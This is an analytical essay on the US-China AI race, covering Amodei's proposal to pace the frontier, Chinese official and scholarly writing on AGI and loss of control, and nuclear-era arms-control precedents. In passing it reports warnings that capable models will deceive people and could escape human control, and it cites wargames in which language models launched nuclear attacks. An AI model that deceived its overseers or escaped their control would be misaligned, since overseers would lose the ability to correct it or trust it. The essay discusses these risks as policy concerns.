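In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He instead proposed laws that would require testing and embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He treats both dominance and catastrophe as main concerns in his essays, which makes them a useful test of whether a government can act on both.

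### Whether the two aims fit together

Amodei would allow American companies to slow down only by as much as they lead China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his warning that if they slow down more, Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". But Amodei also thinks "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. The American lead is only about five months, even on the rough estimate that counts Anthropic's unreleased models. If both countries can move equally fast, American companies could delay by only about five months without falling behind.

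The plan therefore works only if the lead grows or China slows down too. To increase the lead, Amodei wants to stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, tighten security at AI companies and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States already has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more than a few months of research. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese competitor, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast.

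If that is right, an American company could slow to the Chinese pace and keep its whole lead. Work that would take 12 months at full speed would take about 23, giving the company 11 more months for safety. This is close to the lower end of what Amodei wants.

If Parrack's figure were right and American companies were moving 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing by almost a year of Chinese progress every year. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best American models on sale. Chinese companies probably make up much of the difference by copying. That weakens the case for relying on computing power, but slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy, so a slowdown might shrink the lead less than Amodei's rule suggests, at least until the two sides are level.

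Parrack also doubts that working at full speed always produces faster progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. More time would also let companies protect their models from theft, which could erase their lead overnight.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates have proposed would affect the race by only 1% or 2%. This estimate is a reasonable argument for tests and audits, but Amodei's speed limits could slow research much more.

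American policy can thus combine slowing down with staying ahead for a year or so, but the two are harder to combine when China has to agree. China would have to accept second place under a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and restrictions on chips would make it harder for China to catch up later. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Amodei's third step requires some people in China to believe that its purpose is safety.

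He writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", where alignment means making AI do what its makers intend. Shultz criticizes him for offering no evidence that China is careless, and says American companies are plainly not preventing these risks. The second point is hard to answer, because the incident that persuaded Amodei to slow down began at an American company.

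Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company in first place might gain if everyone kept their positions. But two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, responded favourably, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. Commercial interest is still a good reason not to let companies decide the pace by themselves.

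### From a better model to domination

Amodei says that even if Chinese projects avoid losing control, they will be able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without demonstrating it. The country with the best model still needs minerals, factories, energy and engineers to produce drones, and military units that can use them, and it may not lead in these.

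Bauschard does not think the United States can simply stop while China continues, but objects to treating "the lead" as a single thing. An advantage matters if it changes what one country can do to the other, as when China can break into American weapons systems and the United States cannot detect or repair the damage. Whether such a capability would bring domination depends on whether it works outside tests, survives countermeasures, lasts beyond the next model release and is available in large enough numbers. Amodei does not address any of these conditions in his drone example.

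A fast intelligence recursion could fill part of this gap in the argument by improving drones, factories and cyber defences together, but only if production kept up with research.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. This criticism is less convincing, because Amodei considers the two cases separately, saying that Chinese projects may lose control and that they will be dangerous "even if they avoid those risks". Bauschard's question about how China would react to an overwhelming American lead is stronger. China might conclude that it was running out of time to act, and attack Taiwan or disrupt American projects.

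Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studies the same step in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and identifies five ways it could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater capacity to produce things
- more influence over what people around the world read, see and believe
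- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the rest

Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. A country would have to use it for specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, an AGI that piloted a drone slightly better than existing software would add little if it cost ten times as much to run. Stokes writes that turning the technology into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

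The list resembles Mitre and Predd's five problems, but Stokes treats loss of control as one of the ways a country could lose power to its rival. That makes sense for an accident that cripples one country's economy or army, but not for the worst case, in which neither country would survive to benefit. Stokes considers both dominance and catastrophe important, and expects policymakers to face a constant tension between rivalry and coordination. Bill Drexel's earlier CNAS report, *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), had similarly listed catastrophe among the stakes of the competition, along with state power, norms of conflict and bioethics.

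Some military writers are far less cautious. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) predicts that AI that exceeds human ability will bring "immediate and total disruption" to strategy and war within about a decade. Militaries adopted earlier weapons slowly, which supports Stokes's more cautious view.

### Rehearsing an intervention against China

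Stokes wants the US government to hold a practice exercise on whether, when and how to act against a Chinese AGI project. The study does not recommend an attack. At an online event, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify an attack.

Timing an intervention would be one of the hardest problems. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. An intervention would make most sense in the second phase. But AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, in which case nobody could tell when that phase had begun. Stokes therefore wants better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of the most advanced systems. Participants in RAND's exercises had the same trouble when a company claimed to have AGI.

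An exercise could be useful even if it persuaded officials never to intervene, since it might show that they could not find the right datacentres or that an attack would gain only a few months. But if China learned of the exercise, it could take it as preparation for a real attack and hide its projects more carefully. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and these would be the obvious place to limit such misunderstandings.

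Another recommendation is for the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. This advice makes sense only if the country that comes second can still catch up, which fits Stokes's claim that being first does not guarantee dominance. By the same logic, China's government has reason to prepare to steal American models.

### Whether there is one race to win

Kahl sees no single finish line in the AI competition between the United States and China. The two countries compete over models, computing infrastructure, technical standards and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots and vehicles, and an advantage in one area does not automatically bring an advantage in the others. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, but China could still lead in spreading cheaper models around the world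 and putting AI into factories. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" division of AI power between the two countries.

Kahl writes mainly about dominance and concludes that neither side is likely to achieve it. The essay discusses catastrophe as a reason for the two governments to talk, since advanced AI will create risks they share.

This describes competition over today's AI well, but it may not describe a world with superintelligence, which could improve a country's position in all these areas at once. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* explicitly argues that the best strategy depends on how far AI progresses. If progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive, which would justify enormous investment in the most advanced models. If AI remains uneven and its progress has limits, a government should care more about adoption. The essay also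 discusses how easily a rival could catch up.

Kahl wrote in January 2026, before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. That acceleration makes superintelligence more likely than it seemed then, but the small gap between American and Chinese models supports Kahl's doubt that one side will get far ahead of the other.

### How the idea of a race spread in Washington

American fears of losing to China took hold in 2017, when China's government announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer traces how companies and their allies then used those fears to ask for money or looser rules.

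| Year | Who | Claim | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Limits on innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead | Less regulation |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | The United States was not prepared for China's progress | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI |
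| 2024 | Campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | California's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead" | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan to win |
| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI had to prevail over Chinese AI | Faster building of datacentres and looser copyright rules |

One US official eventually concluded that Altman's 2017 claim was only "a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and connected every proposal to it. Scale AI and the defence company Palantir both argued for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

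The warnings can be true despite commercial motives. Chinese models did become nearly as good as American ones, and some of the people who gave warnings had no contract to win. But people have used the same warning to support opposite policies, so it gives a government little help in choosing between them. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America wins by sharing its technology.

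Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the 2021 commission, and some of the people who worked on its ideas later joined the White House. According to Transformer, some of President Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Schmidt and Wang later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks. The paper warns that a bid for such dominance would invite sabotage.

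Transformer is not neutral, because its main funder, the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the think-tank work that the article criticises. The site discloses this, and the funding would, if anything, have given it a reason to be gentler. The article has strong evidence that companies benefited from talk of a race, but less evidence that the talk changed any particular decision.

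Transformer claims more broadly that the race to AGI is partly an American invention, because Chinese policy has focused more on using AI throughout the economy. If so, American talk of dominance could help create the race it describes. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

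## What Chinese strategy writing says

Chinese officials write about AI mainly as a technology to spread through the economy and keep under the Communist Party's control. They seldom mention superintelligence, which makes it hard to tell whether China is in the race that American writers describe. But since 2025, two military scholars and a leading Party journal have written that advanced AI could escape human control, though none of them proposed that China give up the technology.

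### How to weigh a Chinese source

The Party supervises what Chinese newspapers and journals print, so a view that appears in them is at least acceptable to the authorities, but it is not necessarily policy. Xi Jinping's speeches carry the most authority, and other officials quote them to show they are following his line. Articles by scholars carry much less authority, even in the Party's own publications.

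These publications also have different readers. The translator David Cowhig explains that the Party runs *Guangming Daily* for academics, writers and scientists, while *People's Daily* is its general political newspaper (Cowhig, 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*). *Qiushi* is the Party's journal of theory. In 2026 it reprinted a professor's *Guangming Daily* article on AI and the law, so an article in *Qiushi* may be one scholar's opinion.

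Other writers' interests may also shape what they write. A security minister has reason to emphasise spies and hackers, and a company founder has reason to sound ambitious to investors. Chinese scholars who meet American experts often write in English for foreign readers, so they may stress cooperation.

### One Chinese term with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the term can also refer to any AI with many uses, such as a language model that translates, writes code and answers questions. A government plan to develop 通用人工智能 could therefore be a plan to build machines as capable as people or only to improve chatbots.

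*全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach"), a draft by Tsinghua University's institute I-AIIG and the technology company Alibaba, merges the two meanings in a single sentence. It describes AI's move from specialised to general-purpose uses as a leap from weak AI to "strong AI", and gives 通用人工智能 in brackets as another name for strong AI.

How often the term appears in official documents is therefore weak evidence of whether the government wants AGI. The meaning is sometimes clear from the surrounding text, and a few Chinese writers avoid the ambiguity by using the English letters "AGI".

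### Intelligentized warfare

The National Defense University trains China's most senior commanders. In 2020 it published an edition of *Science of Military Strategy* that made "intelligentized warfare" the main model for future wars. In this kind of war, each side tries to use AI, autonomous weapons and large amounts of data to make better decisions than its enemy. The idea builds on "informatization", which had shaped Chinese military thinking since the 1990s.

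In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) argues that the Chinese military wants AI to strengthen central command. Western armies expect junior officers to adapt their orders when circumstances change, whereas China would use AI to help senior leaders decide faster and follow operations in detail. The AI would also have to be politically reliable, which could make it less useful if it left out facts or opinions that the Party disliked. If Mayer is right that the Chinese military values AI as a way to strengthen its control, it has a strong reason to fear an AI that nobody controls.

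Mayer nevertheless thinks that Chinese military writers treat AGI as an extension of intelligentized warfare rather than as an ethical problem, and that China might therefore deploy immature systems earlier than democracies would. Mayer is a doctoral student, and the short article gives little direct evidence for this claim. An essay in the Chinese military's newspaper is hard to reconcile with the claim.

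### What two military scholars wrote about AGI

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, published a full-page essay titled *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). The newspaper's editors check articles for agreement with military and Party positions. The essay spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI", so it clearly refers to human-level AI.

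Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu has held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order giving Hu a military merit award. Hu's standing makes the essay good evidence of what senior officers can discuss in public, though not of what they have decided.

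Rong and Hu expect AGI to do more than improve existing weapons, which they say many people see as the limit of what AI can do. Their main reason is that AGI would speed up science and technology, and Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument about superintelligence. Rong and Hu concede that cyber weapons once raised similar hopes, which now look exaggerated.

Rong and Hu expect AGI to favour attack, because fast autonomous weapons could arrive in swarms that are hard to stop. The best defence would then be to strike first, which would make war more likely. Better intelligence might prevent some wars caused by misjudgement, but it could also make leaders overconfident. Rong and Hu mostly assert the attacker's advantage without demonstrating it. Fearon, however, expects AGI to favour the defence once both sides have it.

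Rong and Hu also see a problem with using AGI as a deterrent. The threat loses much of its force if a state does not let AGI fire weapons, but letting it do so means machines decide who lives and dies. They mention wargaming research at Cornell University in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture.

On loss of control, they cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They ask whether people could truly control a powerful AGI but don't answer the question. Their advice is to "boldly embrace it and maintain caution". They write that the first priorities are learning to work with AGI and guarding against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

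Rong and Hu recognise both sides of the dilemma, but they recommend preparation and oversight rather than restraint. In a note after the essay, the editor Ye Chaoyang writes that technological development cannot be stopped. Ye also suggests that AGI may be far away, because people who think they are 90% of the way there may find they have barely passed 10%.

No published debate on AGI and loss of control followed the essay. According to its English translator, Chinese military writers spent 2025 and 2026 on more practical matters, such as buying AI systems, using DeepSeek's models and connecting sensors to command networks. The military may be discussing AGI and loss of control in secret, or it may be occupied with putting today's AI to use.

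Qi Haotian, a civilian scholar, argues in a collection from a Tsinghua University security centre (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*) that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces. A weaker state that doubted its weapons would survive could feel pressure to use them before losing them. This concerns China more directly because it has many fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. Qi proposes that both countries promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Qi expects neither to make voluntary concessions on military AI, and warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

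### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

The main evidence that China's government has other priorities is the AI+ plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It aims for AI adoption of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Cowhig lists its six areas:

- science and technology
- industry
- consumer products
- public welfare
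- government
- international cooperation

A report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025), adds that the plan has eight kinds of supporting measures. The government measures its success by how widely people use AI, which suggests that it is not preparing to bet everything on superintelligence.

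Two researchers outside China reached a similar conclusion. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University found little evidence of an AGI project directed by Beijing and argued that talk of such a project served Western companies. In February 2026, Kyle Chan of RAND addressed whether China cares about AGI, noting that its policy documents rarely refer to it and that Xi did not use the term at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. According to the state news agency's account of that session, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi called for self-reliance and for development that puts applications first.

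Matthew Johnson disagreed in an October 2025 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, arguing that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. Much of his evidence was official use of the term 通用人工智能, which he read as AGI. Rong and Hu's translator objects that most of those passages make more sense if the term means general-purpose AI.

The objection seriously weakens Johnson's case but does not prove the opposite. If the term is ambiguous, some of the passages could still be about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged having no insight into China's defence sector, where a government would be most likely to hide such a project. The case that China has a policy of spreading AI is stronger because it also rests on Xi's stated priorities and the plan's targets, which do not depend on the translation of one phrase.

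In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University takes a position between the two. Lu agrees that Chinese strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but thinks China is moving towards it by a "general-purpose infrastructure path". The government builds computing networks, gets its departments to work together and opens up industries and public services to AI, without committing to one technical route, while the United States concentrates its resources on the best models. Lu thinks the Chinese approach is more stable, but is harder to coordinate and makes it harder to predict when breakthroughs will come.

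China's shortage of computing power complicates every interpretation of its AI strategy. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Parrack estimates that the gap between leading companies is only about 3.5 times, but even that would be a large handicap in a race to build the biggest models. A government in this position might choose to spread AI because it does not believe in AGI or because it does not yet have the computing power to compete for it, and its plan would look much the same in either case.

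Yang Jianlei's essay on *Qiushi*'s website, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?"), gives some support to the second explanation. Yang (2026) writes that China has plentiful electricity, a complete range of industries and millions of factories in which to try AI out, but still depends on others for advanced training chips. Yang wants the country to turn this pressure into an advantage by abandoning the Western habit of simply piling up computing power. If this dependence is why China follows its current path, a large new supply of chips could change its policy.

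Yang also thinks AI is a tool of production and not a form of "digital life", and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgements. This suggests that Yang's position reflects scepticism about superintelligence as well as a lack of chips. The editors offered the essay for readers' reference, so it is better evidence of respectable opinion than of the leadership's plans.

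However, a policy of spreading AI does not rule out automated AI research. According to Cowhig's summary, the AI+ plan's scientific aims include automated research and engineering. A country could pursue these to develop better medicines or materials and find that the same tools also design better AI.

### What Xi and the security minister fear

Official Chinese statements on AI mention loss of control. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for keeping AI under human control at all times. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Control") gave the official interpretation two days later. It compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and says that making AI trustworthy does not mean shackling it. On this view, better control is a reason to keep developing AI.

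Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a much longer account of the dangers on 13 September in a magazine of China's internet regulator. It appeared one day after Amodei called for slower development, probably too soon to be a reply. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks") lists the six risks Chen named.

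| Risk | Chen's examples |
|---|---|
| Threats to the political system | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up conflict |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of what attackers can now do |
| Spying and leaks | Chinese users who give sensitive information to foreign AI products |
| Foreign monopoly | Technology controls that some countries justify by national security |
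| Disruption of government and society | Opaque algorithms, corrupted data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| Changes in warfare | Military AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

The list does not include an AI that escapes everyone's control. When Chen discusses AI agents, he worries that someone could remotely take over the permissions of a popular open-source tool nicknamed "Lobster". *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, notes that he never mentions human extinction. Halter (2026) observes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's Great Fear of AI") that Chen borrowed phrases from Xi's Shanghai speech and that the Party worries most about its own hold on politics.

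Chen is the minister responsible for spies and secret police, so he would naturally put political threats first, and the order of his list does not show how the whole government ranks them. His omission of loss of control is still informative because Xi had raised it two months earlier.

Political threats of this kind do not create the dilemma that superintelligence does, because a government can respond to deepfakes with censorship, surveillance and rules for companies while it continues to build better models. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen asked for a monitoring platform, stronger security reviews and new laws, but also for more research on AI chips and software. That research would help China develop advanced AI faster.

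Chen's second and sixth risks concern a rival's lead. He wrote that AI had brought a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities and threatened China's essential computer systems. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using the two American models against China. Chen also argued that in war, whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. He shares the fear of falling behind found in American writing, but he worries about hackers and targeting rather than superintelligence.

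### An intelligence explosion in the Party's journal

*Qiushi* went much further in mid-November 2026, publishing an article that warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

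The translation is uncertain here too, though less seriously. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some Chinese readers understood it that way. Under either translation, the journal was warning of a catastrophe that would threaten everyone's survival, a risk that Chen's list left out.

The article matters because the Party's main theory journal would be unlikely to publish such a claim if the leadership considered it foolish. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view, but it does not show that policy has changed, and it did not call for slower development. It appeared a few days before Xi and Trump met and discussed AI guardrails, so the editors may have wanted to prepare readers for those talks. Five months earlier, *Qiushi*'s website had carried Yang's warning against exaggerated fears of machines, so both positions are evidently acceptable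 within the Party.

### Chinese laboratories and self-training models

Chinese AI companies are more open about their ambitions than the government is. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Zhipu's head, Zhang Peng, has said his company exists to explore what AGI ultimately is. Official plans, by contrast, were about spreading AI through the economy.

Some Chinese AI companies now talk about recursive self-improvement too. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's phrase might mean a model that runs its own training without people, or one that also designs a better successor. Only the second would be an intelligence recursion. Either way, Zhipu is describing a goal rather than a result, and companies have a reason to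 announce ambitious goals because they attract investors.

Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may see self-training mainly as a way to save labour and use scarce chips more efficiently. A company with that view could automate its research without preparing for the effects of rapid recursive self-improvement, even if the government had not decided to seek superintelligence.

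Another reason for the lack of alarm is that Chinese models are behind. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Huawei sells AI chips and would benefit if they did. But the measured gap with American models is only a few months, so Chinese developers could face the same problems soon.

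### Whether anyone proposes to hold back

The clearest Chinese call for restraint comes from Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. In January 2026 a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed him about superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, or "Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"). English excerpts appeared the next month under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

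Zeng regards AGI as a useful tool, but thinks superintelligence could become a life-like entity with its own awareness, whose thoughts people might not understand. AI companies now teach models human values partly by having people rate the models' answers. In *Superintelligence development*, Zeng (2026) expects this method to fail on a system more intelligent than its teachers. He hopes such a system could instead develop moral intuition and empathy by itself. He thinks it "is better to slow down a bit" until there is a solid foundation for safety.

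This is a request to delay the capability, not to give it up. It works only if development can stop between AGI and superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before an AGI can automate AI research. If they are right, Zeng's distinction would leave too little time to slow down, unless the slowdown also covered automated research.

Zeng's views are respectable in China but do not bind the government. *People's Daily* carried his views, and *China Daily* carried them with a note that they were not necessarily its own. He helps lead China's AI safety institute with the scientists Xue Lan and Andrew Yao. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people and called for attention to existential risks.

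Officials have come closest to Zeng's position when speaking to foreign audiences. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the institute that drafted the treaty of Scher and colleagues, includes these statements:

- China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".
- Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries".
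- Xi called in 2026 for a global governance framework based on consensus.

MIRI's collection contains requests for rules, warning systems and cooperation, but no official proposal for a compute cap or a ban on superintelligence. MIRI wants a halt, so it had reason to include any official who had asked for one. The Tsinghua scholars who favour cooperation do not propose either measure. Xiao Qian proposes expert talks, joint discussion of safety tests and better communication about AI incidents. Sun Chenghao lists loss of control among the dangers both countries share, but considers even a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

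Beijing has also rejected American appeals to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Thorbecke writes that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the appeals as an attempt to hold China back.

Many Americans conclude that the United States cannot slow down because China will not. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, often heard this argument from people who admitted knowing little about China. Chinese texts support it only in part. They contain no offer to give up superintelligence, but Amodei's plan, the best-known American proposal in September, would have kept the United States ahead. China's refusal of such terms does not show how it would respond to a limit that bound both countries equally and that each could check.

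## How states have treated technologies that promised dominance

Since 1945, states have rarely given up a technology they expected to decide the balance of power. They have banned weapons they considered nearly useless, and the two superpowers limited one destabilising system that each could monitor from space. Stronger states have also bombed the nuclear programmes of weaker ones. Dealings between the United States and China over AI since 2022 mostly fit this pattern.

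### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so in August 1949. During those four years, some Americans wanted to make the monopoly permanent. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

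The US government rejected preventive war. NSC-68, the secret 1950 policy paper that shaped American strategy in the early Cold War, argued that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. The same year, the Air Force suspended the head of the Air War College after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

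The United States had a strong practical reason not to exploit its atomic monopoly, because it had so few bombs. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1949 a military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but not a Soviet surrender. The monopoly also did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

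A monopoly on a new weapon was thus worth much less in its first years than it appeared. This supports Fearon and others who expect a long delay between an AI breakthrough and usable military power. But the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons by 1955, including hydrogen bombs. If the Soviet Union had needed ten years to catch up instead of four, an American president would have been much more tempted to exploit the monopoly.

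American officials also expected the nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. Groves thought it might last 20 years, partly because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's good uranium ore. But the Soviet Union found enough ore in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave it the design of the American plutonium bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

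### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. A country could switch a peaceful plant to making weapons, and the committee did not think inspectors alone could prevent this. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June. He added penalties for violators that no country could veto, and the United States would hand over its bombs only once the controls were working.

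Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. Even after the last American bomb was gone, American scientists would have known how to build another. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and no plan could work without the Soviet Union.

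Historians still argue about whether either government was sincere. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech. Even if both governments had been sincere, they would have had trouble agreeing on who should accept limits first. Amodei's plan for pacing AI has a similar weakness, since it calls for China to accept limits while the United States keeps its lead.

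### A ban on weapons thought to be of little use

Unlike the Baruch Plan, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 became international law. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and more than 180 countries have joined. President Nixon had already renounced these weapons for the United States in 1969.

Governments found it fairly easy to agree to ban biological weapons because they did not expect to lose much. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. Countries with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones, and had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could make. American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that sprayed germs could cover very large areas, so the weapons may have been more useful than most leaders believed. But the leaders' low opinion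 of them was enough to make a treaty possible.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines, to hide a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

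Cheating was easy to hide because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons. Cheating did little to upset the balance of power, because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack on either side. A country that secretly kept working towards superintelligence while its rival kept a promise to stop might gain far more.

### A treaty against defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the closest precedent for two rivals giving up a possible path to dominance. A country with missile defences might attack first and then shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived. Each side would therefore see the other's defences as a threat and build more missiles to overwhelm them.

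The Soviet government took years to accept this reasoning. When American officials put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967, he replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that banned either country from defending its whole territory and limited each to two defended areas with 100 interceptors each. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one area.

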